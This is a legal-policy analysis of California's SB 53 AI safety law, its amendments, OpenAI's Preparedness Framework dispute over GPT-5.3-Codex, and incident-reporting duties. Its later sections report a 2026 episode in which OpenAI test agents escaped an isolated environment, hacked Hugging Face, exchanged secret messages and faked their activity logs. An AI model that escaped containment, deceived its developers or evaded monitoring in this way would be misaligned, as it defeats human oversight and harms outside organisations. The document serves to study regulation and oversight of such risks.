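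Newsom's first reason, the objection about size, applies at least as well to SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue threshold for the heavier duties, which narrows its coverage further. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made much the same objection to SB 53, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer of an influential model and quoting the working group's warning against thresholds based on a developer's size. The objection cannot explain why Newsom accepted one bill and not the other. His call for rules based on evidence explains the difference better, because SB 53 followed the report he commissioned and requires developers to give the state information.

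Industry also opposed the bill heavily. According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, 165 companies and organisations registered against it. Newsom's veto message does not show how much this opposition influenced him. Opponents may have cared a great deal about liability, though he never mentioned it.

### From a whistleblower bill to "No liability"

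SB 53 was modest when Wiener introduced it in February 2025. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) describes it as largely a whistleblower protection bill for workers at AI companies, without SB 1047's reporting and auditing requirements. The Senate passed it in that form, 37 to 0.

The working group's report in June gave Wiener grounds to expand SB 53. One of the group's three leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had lobbied against SB 1047, yet MultiState found that the principles in the draft report closely resembled the vetoed bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the report's main subjects as transparency, incident reporting, independent evaluation and which developers a law should cover. The Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53, named four recommendations that the bill put into effect, on published safety practices,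 assessments before release, incident reports and whistleblowers. Neither list includes liability for harm. The report therefore gave Wiener little support for bringing liability back, though the omission does not amount to a recommendation against it.

Senator Scott Wiener announced the expanded bill on 9 July 2025. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he presented it as writing the companies' existing voluntary commitments into law. MultiState reports that he ended one social-media message about the amendments with "No liability".

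After SB 53 passed, Senator Scott Wiener stated in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision* that the bill does not impose "any new liability for harms caused by AI systems". The act leaves existing claims in place.

The July text had no duty of reasonable care, no ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model and no requirement for a way to shut a model down. But legislators then strengthened it in some respects. On 16 July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments that would require incidents posing an imminent threat to be reported within 24 hours, and annual third-party audits from 2030. The committee chose 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

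The wording of the central duty also changed over the summer. In the committee's summary of the early July text, developers had to "write, implement" and publish their protocols. The same committee's summary of the 2 September text adds "comply with". "Implement" may already have meant much the same, but the addition made it explicit that developers had to follow their own frameworks. By then legislators had also lowered the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

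### What the September amendments removed

The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill on 29 August with an amendment that weakened it, according to the San Francisco Public Press, and legislators weakened it again on 5 September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists thirteen recent amendments in its analysis of the 5 September text. The table shows those that removed the most from the bill.

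| Change | What it removed |
|---|---|
| The maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million | Nine-tenths of the largest possible penalty |
| Theft of model weights, or tampering with them, became reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury | Reports of thefts that have not yet hurt anyone |
| Loss of control of a model became reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury | Reports of incidents that only damage property |
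| False statements stopped counting if the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time | Penalties for honest and reasonable mistakes |
| Developers send OES confidential summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, instead of publishing their assessments | The public's access to those assessments |
| Whistleblower protection no longer covers contractors | Protection for outside testers and auditors who report a danger |
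| The audits planned for 2030 disappeared | Regular independent checks on whether developers follow their frameworks |
| The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million | The heavier duties for developers between the two figures |

Some of these changes are defensible. If a company risked a penalty for every honest error, its lawyers would probably make its public statements as vague as possible. Keeping internal assessments confidential may also improve security, since a detailed account of a model's dangers could help an attacker. The trade groups argued that even the confidential summaries were risky unless the state protected them well.

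The change to the reporting of stolen weights is much harder to defend. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told the San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model can remove its safeguards through further training. The theft may injure nobody, and an attack using the model may come months later. If developers have to report a theft only after it leads to an injury, they don't have to warn the state while it could still use the warning.

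The audit requirement was probably gone by 2 September, although the San Francisco Public Press calls its removal a last-minute deletion and the committee's list appears in an analysis of the 5 September text. The committee's July analysis lists six main improvements to the bill, the sixth of which is audits. Its analysis of the 2 September text repeats the first five almost word for word but omits audits. Legislators most likely removed the requirement in the Appropriations Committee at the end of August.

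Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for the individual changes. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, said the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics all took part in the discussions. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener held talks with the trade group TechNet. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who was behind particular edits, Wiener's office said it could not answer.

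The Assembly passed the final bill by 57 votes to 7 on 12 September 2025, and the Senate by 29 to 8 the next day. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto.

### Whether the trade was worth it

One view is that Wiener had to give up liability to get any law enacted. The drop in opposition supports this view. SB 1047 had 165 companies and organisations against it, while the committee's analysis of the final SB 53 lists nine opponents, four of which would have accepted the bill with further amendments. Anthropic, a company the law would bind, supported SB 53. SB 1047 had also passed both houses but did not get the governor's signature, which the narrower bill did.

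The committee cautions that some groups may not have had time to update their positions. A larger problem is that the two bills differ in many ways besides liability. SB 53 also dropped the shutdown requirement, the early audits, the new state board and the duties that SB 1047 placed on operators of large computing clusters. Anthropic's letter of support praised SB 53 for avoiding the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates", which were separate from liability. The fall in opposition shows that a lighter bill was easier to pass, but not which of the missing parts had been the obstacle.

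The order of events also weakens this view. Wiener had announced "No liability" by 9 July. The audits, the protection for contractors and the $10 million penalty were all removed after that, so giving up liability was not enough to satisfy the bill's opponents. The trade groups still objected to the final version, complaining that a company could face a $1 million fine for a "possible paperwork error" and asking for 60 days to correct mistakes.

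Critics argue that California gave up the part of the law that mattered. They have a strong case on the size of the penalties. A first violation of SB 1047 that caused harm could have cost the developer of a newly trained model more than $10 million, and the limit rose with the cost of the model. SB 53 caps each violation at $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any large frontier developer. A penalty of that size would hardly affect a company's decision about whether to delay a valuable release by several months, although the publicity might.

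SB 53 penalizes developers for failing to publish or report, making false statements, or departing from their own frameworks. A developer that did none of these would owe no penalty, however many people died. A common version of the criticism gets this wrong, as when the San Francisco Public Press treats the $1 million as the maximum penalty for causing a mass-casualty event and divides it by 50 victims to get $20,000 per life. A developer that committed several violations could owe more than $1 million even if nobody was hurt.

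SB 53 is stronger than SB 1047 in one respect. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have fined a developer for breaking its safety duties only if the violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can fine a developer for failing to follow its own safety framework, even without harm or an imminent threat. Woodside also defends SB 53's transparency requirements as "evidence-generating policy", which was the working group's reasoning too.

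The most serious loss was probably the duty of reasonable care, more than the penalties attached to it. That duty would have let the state challenge a developer whose protocol was too weak, which it cannot do under SB 53. Litigation would probably have been slow and expensive, because judges would have had to decide what counted as careful in a field where experts disagree about which tests work. Cautious developers might also have spent years unsure of what the law required. But these problems don't make a standard chosen by the developer an adequate substitute.

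In 2026 Wiener and others argued that the veto had been a mistake. The text of SB 1047 supports their argument most clearly on incident reporting. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, SB 1047 would probably have required OpenAI to report the incident within 72 hours, if the escape had demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. It is less certain that the bill would have prevented the attack. Its ban on unreasonably risky models exempted developers that were only training or reasonably evaluating a model. Its duties to secure the model and take reasonable care applied from before training, but the Attorney General would have had to prove that OpenAI had breached them.

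The legislature had an option between SB 1047 and the law it passed. The version of SB 53 that the privacy committee approved in July 2025 imposed no liability for harm, but it required annual audits and protected contractors who reported dangers. California could restore either provision without reopening the argument about who should pay when a model causes a catastrophe.

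## The duty to publish a framework and follow it

SB 53 sets out most of a developer's duties in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code. Subdivision (a) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework on its website. A developer that publishes a framework but does not follow it violates this subdivision, even if it has made no false statements.

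### Who has to publish, and about what

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model it intends to take past 10^26 operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer, so splitting the work into stages does not keep a model under the threshold. The revenue test covers the previous calendar year and includes affiliates, so a small laboratory inside a very large company counts as large.

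According to the act's text in AGORA, a large developer's framework must describe how it approaches ten subjects:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practices into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them;
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company;
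5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. securing unreleased model weights;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing the company so that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

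The act lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets the developer decide what to commit to on each. A framework that never mentioned outside testers would probably not comply, but one that promised to consult them "where appropriate" probably would, because the act sets no minimum for how many tests they run or how much access they get.

A company's existing document may fit these requirements loosely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was published on 15 April, five months before Newsom signed SB 53. Its thresholds are based on "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. OpenAI adds that its safeguards also address many smaller harms, and it may cover the difference in other documents. But a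 threshold designed for events that kill thousands might miss a model that could kill a hundred, so the state could reasonably ask whether such thresholds satisfy the second item on the list.

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act does not define "material", and nobody has to approve the justification.

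### Reports on each model

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. At a minimum, the report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use.

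A large developer must add summaries of four things:

- the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- any other steps it took to fulfil the framework's requirements for that model.

It can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that developers commonly release with a model.

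"Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, so a model that only the developer's own staff use needs no transparency report. But a large frontier developer must send OES, California's emergency services office, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

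Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see the unredacted protocol on request. SB 53 contains no such right, so the state would have to obtain the text through an investigation.

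### False and misleading statements

Subdivision (e) forbids all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers from misleading anyone about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. The ban appears to cover blog posts, interviews and testimony, because it is not limited to the documents the act requires. However, the act's penalties apply only to large developers.

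A statement can be misleading without being false. For example, a developer might quietly remove a safety test that its model failed, then announce that the model had passed every test in its safety programme.

The ban does not apply to a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely declares a model safe without looking at the test results acts in good faith but not reasonably. The exception covers only statements, so it does not protect a developer that sincerely misunderstood its framework and failed to follow it.

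### A rule that the company writes

Under section 22757.15(a), a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty, even if it discloses the failure. Suppose such a developer promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, but falls behind schedule, skips the test and admits this in its transparency report. It would owe nothing under a pure disclosure law, because it published everything required and deceived nobody, but it would face a penalty under this section for skipping the test.

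The state enforces a rule whose content the developer wrote. A court would ask what the developer committed to do in its framework and whether it did it, not whether a promised test was a good idea or whether a reasonable developer would have run it.

The provision has no exception for small departures. CalMatters' Digital Democracy page *SB 53* summarises an earlier version of the bill that would have had auditors assess, from 2030, whether a developer had "substantially complied" with its own protocol. The enacted law's penalty provision lacks that qualifier, although the size of the penalty depends on the violation's severity.

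### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public dispute over this duty began five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then claimed that OpenAI had broken its framework, and therefore the law, by not putting in place the safeguards required for a High rating. Nolan reported the accusation on 10 February in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

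OpenAI based the rating on three tests. The model matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional-level hacking puzzles. On a test of how consistently a model can exploit known kinds of weakness in web applications, it scored 90% against the predecessor's 87%. In the third test, it had to carry out complete attacks on simulated networks, and it succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. It was the first OpenAI model to pass the company's thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI regarded this as necessary but not sufficient evidence of High capability, and applied the rating as a precaution.

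The dispute was over safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developer intended. These safeguards are meant to catch or contain a model that, for example, deceives its overseers or sabotages the company's research. The disputed clause concerns the model's use inside OpenAI, although press accounts focused on its public release.

OpenAI's framework sets out its rules in a table with columns for each capability, its risk and the required safeguards. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. The risk column describes a model that gets past OpenAI's sandboxing or monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI reads this mention of autonomy as a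 condition on the safeguards requirement.

| Question | If a High rating is enough | If long-range autonomy is also necessary | Wording in the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does OpenAI need safeguards against misalignment? | Whenever it uses a High-rated cyber model internally on a large scale | Only if that model also has long-range autonomy | The safeguards column mentions only large-scale internal deployment, while the risk column mentions autonomy |
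| What if nobody can tell whether the model is autonomous? | OpenAI must still show that it has adequate protection | OpenAI need not act until it finds autonomy | The framework lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims that can show protection |
| Does OpenAI have to write a safeguards report on misalignment? | Yes | Only for a model with long-range autonomy | The entry on long-range autonomy calls for a report if a model has High capability in any tracked category |

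In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every model rated High for cybersecurity needed the safeguards. It said it had intended the requirement to depend on the autonomy condition and promised to make this explicit in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI should have either followed its plan or updated it before the release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent commentary on the forum LessWrong, gave nearly the same interpretation before the dispute began. It lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment as a consequence of a High cybersecurity rating, but adds the word "probably".

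### What a court would have to decide

The plain wording favours the Midas Project. The framework sets its requirements in the safeguards column, and OpenAI put conditions there when it wanted them. It limited the safeguards against misuse to external deployment and those against misalignment to large-scale internal deployment. It could have added a condition about autonomy in the same column.

OpenAI's better argument is that the framework ties safeguards to specific risks. The column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and the framework instructs staff to identify the plausible ways a risk could arise in a particular deployment, then choose safeguards for each. If a model needs long-range autonomy to cause the harm described in the risk column, safeguards against that harm serve little purpose for a model that lacks such autonomy.

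Courts must construe SB 53 liberally, but the act has no rule for interpreting a company's framework. A judge might hesitate to penalize a company for breaking an unclear promise, since a defendant normally has a right to fair warning of what the law requires. That concern is weaker here than usual, because the defendant wrote the promise and could have clarified it before the release.

A court that accepted OpenAI's reading would still have to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI's spokesperson said the model had not shown this in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the judgement. But OpenAI conceded in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked it, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped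 benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The system card contains evidence for both sides. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI thought the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the attacks in a test by the security company Irregular that required planning over several stages.

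The two readings therefore differ mainly in what OpenAI has to prove. If a High rating alone triggers the requirement, OpenAI could still rely on the model's lack of autonomy as part of its protection, but it would have to demonstrate that lack. If autonomy is a separate condition, OpenAI can go without the safeguards while the evidence is unclear. Nobody can yet measure long-range autonomy well, so the choice of reading might decide the case.

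If the requirement did apply, OpenAI would have had difficulty showing compliance. The company had been monitoring internally deployed models for five months, and by the release the monitoring covered all internal use of Codex through its standard tools. However, the monitoring was asynchronous, so it did not check actions before the model took them. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitoring therefore did not protect against harm in the way a safeguards report on internal deployment would require. The company might have relied on other protections, such as training the model to follow instructions, since the framework allows several kinds.

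OpenAI could also argue that GPT-5.3-Codex never reached the High threshold, because the company had only failed to rule it out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, weakened that argument by writing that the model was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). The system card also described the rating as "activating the associated safeguards".

The good-faith exception could protect OpenAI's public claim that it had complied, if the company believed the claim and had reasonable grounds for it. The exception would not apply to the separate charge that OpenAI had failed to follow its framework, though a court might set a lower penalty for a sincere misreading.

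### What the state did

The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI transparency and safety, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. There is no public sign that it brought a case over GPT-5.3-Codex.

The disputed safeguard came up again in July 2026, after two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, attacked Hugging Face. The models reportedly operated independently for days. In a second article, published on 25 July, Nolan (2026) quoted the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, asking where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. His question is stronger than the February accusation because it accepts OpenAI's own reading. But OpenAI could reply that a closed test is not a "large-scale internal deployment", a phrase the framework's cybersecurity row does not define. The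 attack is also weak evidence of whether GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model, had the same ability.

Several experts told Nolan that the July models had probably crossed the framework's "Critical" threshold as well. A model can reach this level either by finding and exploiting, without human help, previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Johnston thought a plain reading covered the attack but noted that it was unclear whether the flaws the models had used were severe enough for the first test. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models met the standard.

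Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development after a Critical rating until it has "specified" safeguards and security standards adequate for that level. Read literally, this could let the company resume development once it finishes writing the standards. But other passages require safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so a court would probably read the provisions together.

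Nolan's July article describes the framework as a voluntary commitment, while her February article describes OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding under SB 53. OpenAI adopted the framework voluntarily in 2023, but must now follow it if it is the document the company uses to comply with SB 53. A court would have to settle whether it is that document before deciding any of the other points.

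On 16 November 2026, after a formal investigation and a subpoena, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its monitoring and its secure testing environments. These allegations resemble breaches of SB 53's duty to follow one's own framework and its ban on misleading statements. But the complaint's caption cites California's general law on unfair business practices (the UCL) and its public nuisance law, not SB 53.

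OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major developer had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A court could decide whether OpenAI kept its promises without interpreting SB 53's duty to keep them.

### How a developer can lawfully weaken a promise

OpenAI could have avoided the February dispute by adding the words "if the model also has long-range autonomy" to its framework before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. It would then have had to publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. Johnston told Nolan that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it does not violate the plan or lie about it.

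Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. It published the new policy and its reasons, as SB 53 requires of a developer that weakens its framework. The act does not let the Attorney General reject a justification as unconvincing. If the justification were materially false or misleading, the state could sue over the statement, but winning would not restore the pledge.

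The 30-day period also allows a framework to change before the public knows. Suppose a developer weakens its framework on Monday, releases a model under the new terms on Tuesday and publishes the change four weeks later. Until then, the public would be comparing the company's conduct with a promise it had already withdrawn. The developer could argue that it followed the framework in force on the day of release and published the change on time. The state could answer that the act requires developers to follow the framework they publish, so an unpublished revision cannot excuse a breach. The act does not settle the question, but a rule that changes take effect only on publication would.

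Some frameworks let the company lower its safeguards without revising the text. OpenAI may do so if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. An adjustment under this clause follows the framework, so SB 53's rule on material modifications might never apply. OpenAI would still have to acknowledge the change publicly, but only because it chose to include that promise in its framework.

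A company can also keep ambitious promises out of its statutory framework. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that covers the ten subjects, but not to include every safety commitment it has made. If a pause pledge appears only in a separate voluntary policy, the duty to follow the framework does not cover it. The ban on misleading statements might apply, for example if the company claimed to be following the policy after it had stopped. In the Anthropic example, the act's rules on modifications would therefore govern the change only if the Responsible Scaling Policy formed part of the company's framework under SB 53.

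### Whether binding promises become vague promises

A common objection to requiring companies to follow their own frameworks is that the companies choose the wording. Once a broken promise can lead to a penalty, lawyers have a reason to replace "we will pause training," which the state can enforce, with "we may consider pausing," which creates almost no obligation. The frameworks may become less informative as a result.

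Companies were already using conditional language in their frameworks before SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks in December 2025 and found conditional phrases attached to many of the most serious steps. xAI had loosened its wording by August 2025, a month before Newsom signed the act. Companies may have been anticipating regulation, but competition and ordinary caution could produce the same language.

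The scores from Stelling and colleagues would make a good baseline for measuring the effect of SB 53 because they describe the frameworks just before the law came into force. No one appears to have rescored the same companies on the same criteria since. The Future of Life Institute found that four large developers had weakened their pause pledges by June 2026, but it examined the substance of particular pledges and did not compare the precision of whole documents before and after January. The claim that SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer is plausible but still rests on individual cases.

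The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute supports a slightly different concern, that legal pressure may lead companies to make promises that are more precise but cover less. In the system card it released with the model, OpenAI promised to clarify its wording in a way that would reduce the number of models that need safeguards against misalignment. More precise promises are at least easier to check, and critics can see what a company has left out.

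One reply to the objection is that SB 53 limits vagueness by prescribing the ten subjects a framework must cover. This stops a company from omitting internal use or the security of its model weights, but does little to make it describe either one specifically. An earlier version of the bill required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", according to CalMatters, but legislators removed the phrase when they replaced the "safety and security protocol" with the "frontier AI framework". SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring a protocol precise enough that an outsider could readily tell whether the developer had followed it. Under either rule, a company would still choose its own safeguards, so it could comply with clear but minimal commitments.

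Another reply is that public criticism discourages vague promises even where the law does not. Outsiders do read these documents closely. In the February dispute, for example, Fortune published the Midas Project's accusation five days after the model's release. But the group could make this accusation only because OpenAI had written down a fairly specific requirement. Critics can still compare vague frameworks with better ones, as Stelling and colleagues did, though nobody has shown that a low score makes a company lose customers or investment.

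## The duty to report safety incidents

SB 53 also requires frontier developers to report certain safety incidents to the state. Because this is a duty to disclose, it applies even if nobody was at fault for the incident. The first serious test of the duty came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. California says OpenAI did not have to report the attack. That is almost certainly right under three of the act's four categories of incident, but doubtful under the fourth, which concerns models that deceive their developers.

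### The four categories

The act's text in AGORA lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- compromised weights: someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this "results in death or bodily injury";
- catastrophic harm: harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- loss of control: a developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury";
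- deception: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Compromised model weights or a loss of control must be reported if even one person is injured as a result. The catastrophic harm category uses the act's definition of catastrophic risk, which sets thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm.

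Deception is reportable only if it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If a model doing routine programming work for its developer falsifies its activity record to hide from staff that it has given itself extra permissions, that could be a reportable incident. If researchers had set up the same situation to test whether the model would cheat, the deception would not be reportable. Developers run such tests to find problems early, and a duty to report every positive result would make serious cases harder to spot and give companies a reason to test less.

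### Who must report, and how quickly

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it, compared with 72 hours under New York's similar law. The report must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later.

The duty applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, wrongly describes it as a duty of large frontier developers. This distinction has little practical effect for now, because only large developers face the act's civil penalties.

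Outsiders can't easily tell which companies must report incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) listed two publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. Other companies may have passed the threshold of 10^26 operations without saying so. The act encourages reports about less powerful models but doesn't require them. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told California legislators in August 2026 that one of her company's recent incidents had involved a model below the frontier, and asked whether the computing threshold was still in the right place.

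Members of the public can also report incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed a report about the attack on its systems. OES must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The authority does not have to be OES.

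This emergency rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, which outside the deception category means that someone has already suffered harm. If a thief copied a model's weights and threatened to use them against a hospital, SB 53 would not require a 24-hour warning until somebody got hurt. This limit may be an accident of drafting, since the 24-hour rule predates the September 2025 amendments that restricted some categories to incidents that, in the words of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, "actually result in harm".

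### What happens to a report

Incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot obtain them by request. A detailed report could reveal trade secrets or show attackers how a developer's defences failed, and companies may be more candid if they know rivals won't read their reports. OES and the Attorney General may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first strongly consider risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

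Beginning on 1 January 2027, OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report containing anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. There are so few known frontier developers that if OES describes a single incident in any detail, informed readers will probably guess the company. OES may therefore have to leave out the details that would make the report useful. The report will also cover only the incidents that reached OES. If companies submitted nothing in 2026, the first edition could be almost empty, even though several models broke into other organisations' systems that summer.

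California may eventually stop receiving some reports directly. OES can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then comply with SB 53 by following the federal rule, even if that rule doesn't require reports to California.

### Summaries of risks from internal use

Large frontier developers also send OES summaries, normally every quarter, about catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The act requires OES to limit access to these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and it also exempts the summaries from public records requests.

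The summaries could warn the state earlier than incident reports, because a developer must submit them even if nothing has gone wrong. However, they cover the developer's assessments, not individual events. A developer that noticed its models probing the limits of a test environment would have to mention this only if it was part of an assessment of catastrophic risk. The summary could also be brief, since the act sets no minimum level of detail.

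Jonathan Snow, the OES deputy director for homeland security, told a joint legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that OES had opened a secure portal for incident reports, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He said OES would use the quarterly summaries to look for patterns of risk that attackers might exploit. He did not say whether any summaries had arrived, so the public doesn't know whether OpenAI's summaries gave OES any sign of trouble before July.

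### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, KQED reported, because the filters would have hidden the models' full ability. OpenAI kept the models in an isolated environment, connected to the outside only through an internal service for fetching software. The models found a way through that service to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they apparently expected to find answers to the test. OpenAI had asked them to hack, but it had not asked them to leave the environment or attack another company.

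The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for the August hearing, cites Hugging Face's count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. It announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged its models' role on 21 July.

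*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the local news site Mission Local, summarises an independent investigation by METR. About 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on their own) found an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI limited the investigation's scope. It covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

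John Lindsay, who represented OpenAI at the hearing, attributed the attack to three unusual conditions: the agents' improvised way of communicating, an exceptionally persistent model that OpenAI used only internally, and reduced safeguards during the test. He said OpenAI had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also broken into outside organisations' systems. Pho said SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

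### Three categories that probably did not apply

The compromised-weights category requires a death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported one. The Attorney General's later complaint alleges that agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Even if they used that access to reach a model's weights, the duty to report would not change unless someone had been injured or killed.

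The incident fits the category of catastrophic harm more closely in some ways. The models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the ways the act says a catastrophe can arise. But the attack was too small. Stolen data might qualify as a loss because the act counts intangible property, but nobody has estimated the damage at anywhere near the $1 billion threshold.

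The more natural reading is that a risk of catastrophe "materializes" when the catastrophe occurs. The wording leaves some room for a broader reading, in which a risk of billion-dollar damage materializes when the dangerous event happens, and any resulting harm, however small, makes the event reportable. But the category would then cover many minor incidents that the legislature seems to have wanted to exclude.

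The incident also lacks the injury that the loss-of-control category requires. OpenAI might also have disputed that it had lost control. When Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan raised the subject at the hearing, Lindsay replied that the term has technical and legal meanings and he could not classify the incident while the investigation continued. The company seems to have been less cautious in private. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

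### Whether the models' deception was reportable

The deception category has four elements, each of which can be argued either way. It does not require injury or damage.

| Element | Evidence that the attack met it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer | Agents faked parts of their activity logs and exchanged secret messages | Breaking through a software flaw is not deception in itself |
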